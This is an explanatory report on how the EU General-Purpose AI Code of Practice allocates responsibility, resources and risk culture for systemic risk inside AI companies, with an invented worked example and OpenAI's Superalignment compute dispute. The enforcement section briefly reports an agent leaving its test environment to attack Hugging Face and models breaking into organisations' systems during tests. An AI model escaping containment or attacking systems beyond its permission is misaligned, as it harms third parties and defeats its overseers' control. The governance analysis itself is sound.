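# Who Answers for Systemic Risk Inside AI Companies: Responsibility and Risk Culture under the EU Code of Practice

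## The EU rules and the company bodies they address

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts drafted it over about nine months, with comments from companies and civil society, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to companies with the most advanced models. Under its Commitment 8, a company allocates responsibility for large-scale risks from its models, gives the responsible people enough resources, and promotes a healthy risk culture among its staff. The AI Act contains very little on these matters, so the Code's legal standing is especially important here.

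### Which models, and which duties

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The Act sets stricter rules for a small group of them, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk here means a risk of large-scale harm, for instance to public health, security or society as a whole, that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

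Under Article 51, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with this summer's changes, a model enters the class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes high impact when training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication). The provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument.

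The compute threshold is becoming outdated. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it. The amended Act still sets it at 10²⁵.

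Article 55 adds four duties for providers in this class:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the development, the sale or the use of the model;
- track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
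- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 does not mention boards, executives, auditors or staff. Under a literal reading, a company whose head of product orders the tests, judges the results and approves the release can meet all four obligations as well as a company with an independent risk committee. Recital 114 comes closest to a governance rule. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. Recital 114 gives risk-management policies as one example of how a provider might assess and mitigate systemic risks, and accountability and governance processes as an example of such policies.

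Article 55's silence on who is in charge of a risk looks deliberate, because Article 17, which covers high-risk AI systems such as certain tools for hiring or credit scoring, does require an accountability framework for management and other staff. One can still argue that nobody can "assess and mitigate" a risk across a large company unless somebody is in charge of it, and recital 114 supports that reading. But a provider that disagrees can point to the wording of Article 55.

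### What a signature proves

The Code fills the gap for companies that sign it. A company that has signed the Code or one of its chapters is a Signatory, and each Signatory with a systemic-risk model writes a Safety and Security Framework. The Framework must describe, among other things, how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. The company must confirm the Framework no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission of the model, and no later than two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office then gets unredacted access within five business days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office can therefore see how the company allocates responsibility, at least on paper.

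Signing the Code has a modest legal effect. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Compliance with a harmonised standard brings a "presumption of conformity", which means the authority has to treat the provider as compliant on the points the standard covers unless it can show otherwise. The Code brings no such presumption. Companies that sign signal an intent to adhere, and the European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether they do. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Article 101 of the Act supports the point about fines, since it requires the Commission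 to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

A Signatory with an impeccable risk committee can still breach Article 55 if its evaluations are poor. Neglecting Commitment 8 does not in itself break the law, but the Signatory loses its ready-made proof of compliance. To establish a breach, the Commission would still have to tie the neglect to one of Article 55's four duties, most plausibly the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

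The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, closed the simplest route by which the Commission might have extended Commitment 8 to companies that never signed the Code. Under the old Article 56, which the Future of Life Institute still reproduces, the Commission could approve a code by an implementing act (a binding measure that applies a law in detail) and give it "general validity within the Union". The Omnibus removed that power. According to recital 41 of the new regulation, codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity, so formal approval is not strictly necessary. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate after hearing from the AI Board, which represents the member states, and providers may rely on a code that passes. The Commission can still write common rules under Article 56 if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, but the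 Commission and the Board have confirmed this Code as adequate.

### Who has signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 signatories as of 9 September 2026. The large ones are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter.

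The list of signatories is a poor guide to which companies have to act on Commitment 8. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that neither have nor plan a systemic-risk model may choose to sign the safety chapter, and the list does not separate them from the rest. The chapter probably has practical consequences only for xAI and most of the seven large companies.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. TechInformed reported in 2025 that Meta had called the text too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path". xAI criticized the chapters it did not sign for "overreach". No Chinese company was on the list of signatories at that time, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were still not on it in September 2026.

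A provider that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". In practice it sends the AI Office a report on how it intends to comply, through the channel the European Commission set up for Signatories' Frameworks. The Commission assesses the report against Article 55 itself. Meta can therefore leave out any account of its board and still have an arguable case, provided it can convince the Commission that it evaluates its models and reduces the risks.

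### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market before then, they have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can now request information, access models to evaluate them, and require providers to reduce risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

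The Commission intends to use these powers sparingly. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* keeps informal technical dialogues with providers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. Staffing may also limit their use. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The chairs of the safety chapter had asked for a safety unit of 100.

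Even so, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Two incidents that summer had given it a reason. In mid-July, an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports both incidents and the requests, which can precede a formal investigation.

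The Commission sent the requests for information on 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). An article on the legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported the requests on 26 August. The article probably used the date of a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, who posted it on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

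It is less clear whether companies had to reply, but the evidence suggests they did. According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU procedure, "simple" usually means that the recipient may decline to answer but risks a fine for answering falsely. As Mondaq explains, the AI Act draws this distinction for certain AI systems that the AI Office itself supervises. Requests to providers of general-purpose models fall under a separate provision, Article 91, and a provider that ignores one faces the same maximum fine as for a breach of Article 55. Virkkunen had announced beforehand that requests would become mandatory in August. In October she described the requests to several Chinese firms as binding, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). The heading is still odd, and lawyers for a reluctant company would surely point to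 it.

Virkkunen said in an interview, reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty received questions on copyright. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Commission left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

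No published account mentions a question about governance. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) relays the most detailed description of the safety questions, which cover protection against theft of a model by people or other AI systems, physical safeguards, access for external evaluators, what the company did with the evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring after release. The question about recommendations comes closest to governance, since an honest answer has to identify who decided whether to follow them. The Commission has not published the questionnaire, so it may include a question about boards or responsible executives. But the reported topics follow Article 55 closely, so governance will probably come up later, if at all, when the AI Office compares a Signatory's Framework with what the company does.

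### The management body and its two functions

The Code has to work for companies from several legal systems, in which "board" means different things. EU financial law has long used a broader term, "management body", for the organ or organs that set a company's direction, run it, and oversee those who run it. The management body's executive function is to make business decisions, and its supervisory function is to monitor and question those decisions and, if necessary, replace the people who make them.

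In a two-tier system, management and supervision have separate boards. A German stock corporation has a management board (*Vorstand*) that runs the company and a supervisory board (*Aufsichtsrat*) that appoints, monitors and can dismiss the management board's members. By law, nobody can sit on both. In a one-tier system, the norm in Britain, Ireland and the United States, a single board does both jobs. Supervision then falls mainly to the non-executive directors, often through audit or risk committees, though executives may also sit on the board and vote.

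American companies fit the term a little awkwardly. Their officers, including the chief executive, run the business, and often only the chief executive also sits on the board. Most of the executive function is then outside the board, and one person belongs to both functions. Most of the developers that matter here are American, so it is useful to know how many of their directors are independent of the chief executive, and what information reaches those directors without passing through him or her.

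### The three lines model

Below the board, large companies commonly organise risk work by the three lines model, formerly called "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors published the current version in 2020. In the first line, the people whose work creates a risk manage it. The second line helps the first, sets limits and checks that the first line keeps to them. The third line, internal audit, examines both and reports to the board.

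At a company that makes frozen meals, for example, the plant manager runs the cooking line and must make sure every batch gets hot enough to kill bacteria. A food safety department sets the minimum temperature, trains the operators, reads the temperature logs and can hold back a batch. Every year or so, internal auditors check whether the food safety department really reads the logs, and they report their findings to the board's audit committee.

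This arrangement depends mostly on who reports to whom. If the head of food safety reports to a plant manager whose bonus is tied to output, the person responsible for holding back a batch needs the goodwill of a boss who loses money when that happens. If the auditors report only to the chief executive, the board hears only the findings that the chief executive chooses to pass on.

Many banks used the three lines model before the 2008 financial crisis and took ruinous risks anyway. One common complaint is that people in each line relax because they trust the other lines to catch problems. Small companies may lack the staff for three separate lines, and the 2020 version of the model allows some blending of the first two, as long as internal audit stays independent of management. The four responsibilities in Commitment 8 (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) follow the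 same pattern, with the board's part counted as a separate responsibility.

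## The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1 has three parts. The first lists the four responsibilities that every Signatory must define: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The second lists five levels of the company across which the Signatory distributes them. The third describes one arrangement, and a Signatory that adopts it is presumed to have fulfilled the Measure. A Signatory can choose a different arrangement but then has to defend its choice.

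### Responsibilities and levels

In the full text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, risk oversight means overseeing the company's processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Risk ownership means managing the risks, those processes, and the response to serious incidents. Risk support and monitoring means helping with the processes and checking them. Risk assurance means telling the supervisory side of the management body, or another suitable independent body, whether the processes are adequate.

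A Signatory cannot drop any of the four responsibilities, but it may add others, such as the final say over releases. Measure 8.1 introduces the four with "includes", and the Code's glossary treats a list introduced by any form of "including" as a minimum.

The five levels are the management body in its supervisory function (or another suitable independent body), the management body in its executive function, the relevant operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an audit department, and external assurance providers such as outside auditors. Only the third part of the Measure matches these levels to responsibilities.

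### The arrangement that earns the presumption

A Signatory gets the presumption if it meets all four conditions below. Small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps (the EU's name for companies just above that size) have to meet lighter versions of three of them.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Lighter version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A specific committee of the supervisory side of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One member of the supervisory side may hold the main responsibility |
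| Risk ownership | Suitable top executives who also run the activities that may create the risk, such as the head of research or of product, with parts delegated to operational managers | None |
| Risk support and monitoring | At least one top executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities | At least one top executive with this task |
| Risk assurance | A relevant party, such as the head of internal audit, with an audit function or equivalent behind it and external assurance as appropriate | The supervisory side of the board periodically assesses the processes itself |

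The oversight condition requires a specific committee or a separate independent body, which rules out a common arrangement in which the whole board discusses safety a few times a year. The Code does not define "independent" here. The obvious reading is independence from the executives whose work the body oversees, so a council that the chief executive appoints and can dissolve would be a poor candidate.

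The conditions on ownership and monitoring refer to members of the management body in its executive function. The drafters evidently meant to include senior executives who are not directors, because the Code's own examples include a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework", and vice presidents rarely sit on boards. If the phrase covered only directors, hardly any American developer could meet these conditions without changing its board, since heads of research at American companies rarely sit on it. The glossary leaves some room for the broader reading because it defines the executive function by its tasks. But it also requires a corporate organ "appointed pursuant to national law", so a cautious company would have its board formally appoint the executives it names.

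The condition on assurance is the loosest. Unlike the condition on monitoring, it does not prohibit the person who gives the assurance from also running research. Read alone, it would let a company appoint its head of research to tell the board that the research division manages risk well. The requirement that internal assurance be "appropriate" probably rules this out, since a board can't rely much on someone's opinion of their own work.

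The lighter version depends on the company's size, not on how dangerous its models are. Under the EU's general definitions, a medium-sized company has fewer than 250 staff and a small mid-cap fewer than 750, and each must also stay under a ceiling for either turnover or total assets. A research company with 200 staff, billions in the bank and no product could therefore qualify on turnover, even if it trained a very capable model. It would not qualify if a larger company owned a big enough stake in it.

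The lighter condition on monitoring for small companies does not repeat the rule that the monitor must stay out of research and product. If that rule still applied, the lighter condition would hardly differ from the ordinary one, so the better reading is that an executive in a small company may handle monitoring while also being involved in research or product.

### Why the monitor may not run research

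Risk owners must run the business activity that creates the risk, because the people running it have the power to reduce that risk. A head of research decides which abilities to train for, how much computing power goes to safety work and when a model is ready. If a safety executive owned the risk instead, that executive would answer for results without being able to change them, while the head of research could go on making those decisions and treat the consequences as another department's problem.

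That same power makes the head of research a poor judge of the risk. Suppose that two weeks before a launch, a test gives ambiguous evidence that the model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and repeating the test properly would take three weeks. A head of research who has promised the launch to the chief executive has a strong reason to interpret the result as reassuring, perhaps without noticing. An executive with no stake in the launch can more easily insist on repeating the test.

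A reasonable objection to this split is that the people who understand a new model best are usually the ones who built it, and an executive outside research may get information late or fail to see what it means. If the Code addresses this, it does so by combining support with monitoring, so that the monitor's staff work alongside researchers as well as inspecting their work afterwards. Whether the staff learn enough depends on the access to information that Measure 8.2 covers.

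The monitor's duties also include conducting risk assessments, which overlaps with the risk owners' duty to manage the assessment processes. The most workable reading is that the owners make sure assessments happen and act on the results, while the monitor's staff carry them out. Under that reading, a company whose evaluators all work under the head of research would need to do more than change one executive's job title.

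The prohibition only bars one person from holding both jobs and does not specify whom the monitor should report to. A chief executive cannot be the monitor, because he or she is responsible for research and product, but the monitor may report to the chief executive, and in most companies has to. The Code also does not protect the monitor from dismissal, whereas EU banking law protects a bank's head of risk.

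### The Commission's study and the three qualifiers

On 28 October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of these rules. The official catalogue names no individual researchers and lists the author as the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission department that includes the AI Office. The study examines how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should prioritise when they implement it. It covers all three measures but concentrates on Measure 8.1, because that measure most needs clarification.

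The study uses the three usual methods of EU legal interpretation: literal (the ordinary meaning of the words), systematic (the surrounding text and related laws) and teleological (the purpose of the rule). It also considers general principles of EU law, above all proportionality (a burden should not exceed what its aim requires) and *effet utile* (a rule should have practical effect). It then notes how the three measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. Its practical recommendations, based on this analysis, are implementation priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

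The legal weight of the study is unclear. Under the Code's recitals, Signatories accept that the safety chapter is to be interpreted in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office. The study is listed in the catalogue as a report, so a company that objects to an item on the checklist can argue that the study is not guidance. However, the company would be disagreeing with the department that assesses its Framework.

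The Measure's three main qualifiers are a good test of these methods, since a company that wants to do little will rely on them.

Under the second part, a Signatory allocates the responsibilities "as suitable" for its governance structure and organisational complexity. This wording accommodates a German company that already has a supervisory board, or a company with too few managers for a long chain of delegation. It applies to how the company allocates the responsibilities and does not make the allocation optional, because the sentence begins with "Signatories will allocate".

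"If available" applies only to the internal and external assurance providers. On a literal reading, a company with no audit department has no internal provider available and can skip that level. It still owes assurance, because assurance is one of the four minimum responsibilities, and the definition requires internal assurance in every case and external assurance only "as appropriate". Somebody else inside the company would have to provide the internal assurance, perhaps a compliance officer with no part in the work under review. Purpose and *effet utile* are also arguments against letting a company with thousands of staff skip the level because it never hired an auditor, since it would be benefiting from its own omission. Proportionality is an argument for more leniency towards a small company whose model barely passes the threshold.

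The phrase "as appropriate" gives the AI Office a standard for checking a company's judgement, because the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. The standard is weakest in its definition of best practice, which depends on what providers of systemic-risk models accept among themselves. If there are only 5 to 15 such providers, as the drafters expected, a handful of companies could turn an arrangement into accepted practice by all adopting it. They would still have to show that it is among the practices that "best assess and mitigate" the risks, and the Code's recitals add that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art.

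The same qualifier opens the list of four conditions, which Signatories meet "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". Even a company with a fairly harmless model cannot skip a condition, because the sentence requires "all of the following". The qualifier probably affects how thoroughly a company must meet each one. For example, an oversight committee might meet twice a year at one company and every two weeks at another.

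### What binds and what is optional

Under the first two parts of the Measure, every Signatory with a systemic-risk model must define all four responsibilities clearly, allocate them across the levels of the company, describe the allocation in its Framework and implement what the Framework describes. A company is presumed to fulfil the Measure if it has the committee, the separate monitor and the audit function, but it can also fulfil the Measure without them if it can justify what it does instead.

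That presumption concerns the Code, not the AI Act, under which only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says the Code has that effect too, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) rightly limits it to the standards. A Signatory that meets all four conditions has a strong claim to have fulfilled Measure 8.1 and can use this as evidence under Article 55.

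The Code does not state whether the AI Office can rebut the presumption. Contrary evidence can usually rebut a legal presumption, and it would be odd if this one protected a company whose risk committee never met.

Two provisions matter for a Signatory with a different structure. One recital encourages alternative means that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep track of its key decisions and its reasons for relying on a particular practice, and to show them to the AI Office on request.

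Some departures are easier to defend than others. A company with a small, mostly outside board could argue that the whole board oversees systemic risk better than a committee would, and the first two parts of the Measure support that argument because neither mentions a committee. A company that buys its assurance from an outside firm because it has no audit department also has a decent case, provided somebody inside takes part. Having a safety executive own all the risk is harder to defend, because the people who create the risk then have no responsibility for it. A large company whose head of research also does the monitoring has the weakest case. The binding parts do not expressly forbid this, but people who check their own decisions are hardly monitoring them, and the recitals require Signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose.

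According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code also informs how the Commission assesses the alternative approaches of non-signatories. An official reading Meta's compliance report may well have the four responsibilities in mind, even though Meta did not sign the Code.

This autumn the White House and several leading American developers released a similar voluntary promise, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, each company must set up robust internal controls, empower an internal team to carry them out, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the team and evaluate the auditor's reports. The committee would mostly meet the Code's condition on oversight, and requiring an external auditor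 is stricter than the Code. But on this description the internal team could work under the head of research, so a company could keep the commitment and still not qualify for the Code's presumption.

### From the third draft to the final text

The Code went through several public drafts. A working group on governance, chaired by former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, dealt with matters such as responsibility inside companies. The European Commission published the second draft on 19 December 2024 and the third in March 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for providers of systemic-risk models, and the final text has ten.

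In the third draft, the commitment on Frameworks referred to governance measures only in general terms, and separate documents held the detail. The final Measure 1.1 explicitly requires a Framework to describe how responsibility is allocated.

The third draft's chairs also wanted measures specific enough for companies to know how to meet them, while recognising less burdensome alternatives with equal or better results. These aims are hard to reconcile, but the final Measure 8.1 serves both by giving every company a broad duty and offering a detailed route to those that want certainty. The chairs had already decided against key performance indicators, and the final Measure has none. It also sets no minimum number of committee meetings, audits or staff.

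Under the third draft, small and medium-sized enterprises and start-ups were to get simpler ways to comply. The final text extends these to small mid-caps, which can have several hundred staff. A research company can do a great deal with that many people, so this change probably has the largest effect on who needs a separate monitor.

Some industry objections to the drafts concerned the requirement that companies give external evaluators time, engineering help, computing power and "non-restrictive" access to models, which critics considered far beyond current practice. These objections do not explain the wording of Measure 8.1, because they were about testing models and the Measure is about assurance of a company's processes. Still, the final Measure is lenient about outside scrutiny, requiring external assurance only "as appropriate".

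Other critics feared too much industry influence. Bryson (2025), in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, reported a worry that the process let regulatory amateurs, many with present or past ties to companies hostile to EU digital rules, bypass the EU's legitimate procedures. The chairs said the AI Office had selected them for their independence, including their lack of financial interests. Whether Measure 8.1 is too soft is a separate question. Its presumption is fairly demanding for a large company, and most of the softness is in the alternatives.

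### A worked example

Tarnholm is an invented company with 2,000 staff and one model above the compute threshold. It has signed the safety chapter and is too big for the lighter version. It has a single board, made up of the chief executive and eight outsiders. The full board hears about safety twice a year, and an audit committee looks at the accounts. The head of safety reports to the head of research and manages 60 people, some of whom test models while others develop ways to make them safer. Tarnholm's Framework gives the head of safety "responsibility for systemic risk". A small internal audit team checks spending and reports to the finance director.

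Tarnholm does not meet the condition on oversight because no specific committee is responsible for it. The board can easily fix this by extending the audit committee's written mandate to systemic risk or setting up a risk committee of outside directors, and by making sure that at least one committee member understands how the company tests its models.

Tarnholm also fails the condition on ownership, although it has the right executives. The heads of research and product make the decisions that create the risk, but the Framework names somebody else as its owner. Tarnholm should make the head of research the owner for training and internal use, and the head of product the owner for releases. Each could delegate parts to the managers of research areas or products. Tarnholm should also decide which of the two leads the response to a serious incident. That is part of ownership, and the old Framework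 left it to the head of safety.

The condition on monitoring is the most instructive. Tarnholm's lawyers could claim that the company respects the prohibition because the head of safety does not run research. But the monitor must be a top executive, and the head of safety is one level down. The head of research is also in charge of the safety team, which comes close to the combination that the prohibition rules out. Giving the head of safety a grander title or a monthly informal meeting with the chief executive would not help much.

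Tarnholm has to make its head of safety a chief risk officer who sits among the top executives and reports to the chief executive. The staff who test models move too, but those who develop safer training methods can stay in research, where their work changes the model directly. This split also avoids an argument over whether a chief risk officer who runs a research group is "responsible for research".

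Tarnholm has no assurance on systemic risk. Its auditors have never examined how the company handles it. To do so, the audit team needs a mandate, one or two people who can follow a model evaluation, and a reporting line to the board committee instead of the finance director. An outside firm could help with the first review.

Before any changes, Tarnholm's three problems differed in seriousness. It lost only the presumption by having no committee, since a board of eight outsiders and one executive can plausibly oversee systemic risk as a whole. The missing assurance was more serious because it breached the binding part of the Measure, which requires every Signatory to define all four responsibilities. The head of safety's reporting line fell between the two, and Tarnholm could have defended it only by showing how a team under the head of research monitored the head of research.

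If Tarnholm can make only some changes this year, it should therefore start with assurance and the reporting line. A company that then meets only three of the four conditions gets no presumption and has to justify its whole arrangement, although using the whole board instead of a committee would be one of the easier things to justify.

Tarnholm must then update its Framework with a version number, a date and a changelog that explains the new allocation. The AI Office gets the full version. Tarnholm has to publish a summary only insofar as it is necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk.

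## Resources and risk culture under Measures 8.2 and 8.3

After Tarnholm's head of safety becomes chief risk officer, she may still have too few evaluators, no money for an outside laboratory, or no chips to repeat an ambiguous test. Measure 8.2 covers those shortages. Measure 8.3 covers the company's risk culture, the shared habits and incentives that affect, among other things, whether anyone wants to repeat the test. Neither Measure has a presumption like the one in Measure 8.1, so even a company that does everything they mention has to argue that it has done enough.

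### The four kinds of resource

In the text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, Signatories must ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to the people who hold the four responsibilities. The resources must be appropriate for the systemic risks and must include people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. This list is a minimum because of the glossary's rule on "including".

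People means enough staff with the right skills, such as a biologist who can judge whether a model's answer would really help someone grow a virus. Money pays for these staff and for outside evaluators. Access to information means, for example, that the monitor sees test results before the release decision and knows the release calendar. Running evaluations and training safer versions of a model require computing power ("compute").

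Compute probably causes the most conflict. The same chips train the next model and serve paying customers, so every hour of safety testing takes an hour of compute from another team. Information is easy to share, but it is also the easiest resource to withhold without leaving a trace, since nobody records which meetings left out the staff who monitor risk.

The Measure does not specify which side of the management body oversees the allocation, so a company could claim that its executives do. The better reading is that the outside directors must be involved, because executives usually make the allocation themselves and the glossary describes the supervisory function as "overseeing and monitoring executive decision-making". The directors need not set the budget, but they need to see the figures and be able to object.

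The head of research owns risk under Measure 8.1, so the company must allocate resources to that person. A cynical company could use this wording to count its entire research budget, including the chips that train its next model, as resources for a risk owner. The Code's rule that it be interpreted according to its purpose should defeat this argument, but a company can avoid the dispute by giving its board separate figures for mitigation, monitoring and assurance.

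The AI Office may not see any of these figures unless it requests the board papers under Measure 10.1, because the Framework has to cover the allocation of responsibility but not of resources.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

OpenAI once made a much more precise promise than anything in Measure 8.2, and outsiders still could not tell whether the company had kept it. In July 2023, two years before the final Code, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and senior researcher Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort".

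The same announcement spread the 20% "over the next four years" and assigned it to the problem of aligning superintelligence, to which OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI had therefore promised a share of the compute it had in July 2023, excluding later purchases, and had not promised the whole share to the new team.

Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six anonymous sources who said the team had never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount in OpenAI's regular compute budget, which was reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra capacity between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part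 in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win compute for it. A board has good reason to review the allocation when a safety budget depends on one person's standing with the chief executive.

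According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Even that figure does not settle whether OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, and suggested several possible meanings. Suppose that OpenAI's compute in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year:

- 20% in each of four years would be 20 units a year, or 80 in total.
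- 5% a year would be 5 units a year, or 20 in total.
- A back-loaded version would be 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the rest of the 20 in the fourth.

A team that received 1 or 2 units in its first year was far behind on the first reading, clearly behind on the second, and on schedule on the third. OpenAI later told US senators that it had committed at least 20% of its secured compute to AI safety over a multi-year period. That wording allows OpenAI to provide most of the compute late in the period and to count work by other teams. The reports are good evidence that OpenAI's managers kept the team short of compute, but weaker evidence that the company had broken the literal promise by May 2024, because three of the four years remained.

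A few ordinary records would have answered the question:

- the amount of compute OpenAI had secured on the day of the announcement, in a stated unit;
- a schedule for the four years;
- a list of the teams and projects whose use counted towards the 20%;
- quarterly figures for compute allocated and compute used, by type of chip;
- a log of refused requests, with reasons.

A company that reassesses its compute budget every quarter must have some records of requests for compute, including those it refused. Under Measure 8.2, a Signatory could send these records to its risk committee each quarter. Even if the committee did not reverse a refusal, the executives would have to explain it to people who do not need the chips themselves.

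The comparison with the Code is limited because the Superalignment team did long-range research and did not check models before release, so it might not have held any of the four responsibilities. Its work fits best under risk ownership, so a head of research could legitimately have divided the compute, subject to the board's oversight. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported that OpenAI said it had moved the team's members into its wider research arm rather than keep them separate. That is a reasonable place for people who develop safety methods, but the move also removes the separate budget line that would let a director see how much compute they get.

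### The duty in Measure 8.3

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and to take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The duty to promote is about effort, so a company with a poor culture may still comply if it is seriously trying to improve. The second duty uses the stronger word "ensure", but the company only has to take appropriate measures.

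The second duty covers people with responsibilities "for managing" systemic risk under Measure 8.1. That could mean only the risk owners, because Measure 8.1 uses "managing" for ownership. But the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* used the same phrase for all the responsibilities, which supports a wider reading that includes monitors and auditors.

The Code does not define "reasoned" or "balanced". A reasoned approach presumably requires people to explain their decisions and change their minds when the evidence changes. An executive might use the word "balanced" against a monitor who objects to every release, and the monitor might use it against an executive who mentions only the benefits.

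The Measure then gives seven "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture, joined by "and/or", so no single indicator is compulsory. A company does not breach the Measure merely because it has never surveyed its staff, and it could offer evidence that is not on the list. It still needs some evidence, because it must promote a healthy risk culture whichever indicators it picks.

### What would count as evidence

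The Code gives clearly communicating the Framework to staff as an example of how leaders can set the tone from the top. An email from the chief executive with a link to the document would nominally satisfy this. Better evidence would be how leaders acted when the Framework was inconvenient, such as whether they delayed a release because a test was incomplete and told staff the real reason.

A company could show that it allows clear communication and challenge of decisions about systemic risk by pointing to a few written objections in its release records, with the answers and at least one decision that changed. Evidence that the people who objected still attend the meetings would also help. A slot for questions at launch meetings proves little if nobody has ever used it.

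Under the indicator on incentives and independence, the company should discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment among the staff who assess and mitigate systemic risk. Useful evidence includes the bonus criteria for the heads of research and product, and the name of the person who writes the evaluators' performance reviews. A company can appear to meet the indicator by tying 5% of every bonus to safety and then paying everyone the full 5%. Shares are a harder problem, because a successful launch enriches evaluators who hold a lot of stock, even if they have a separate reporting line.

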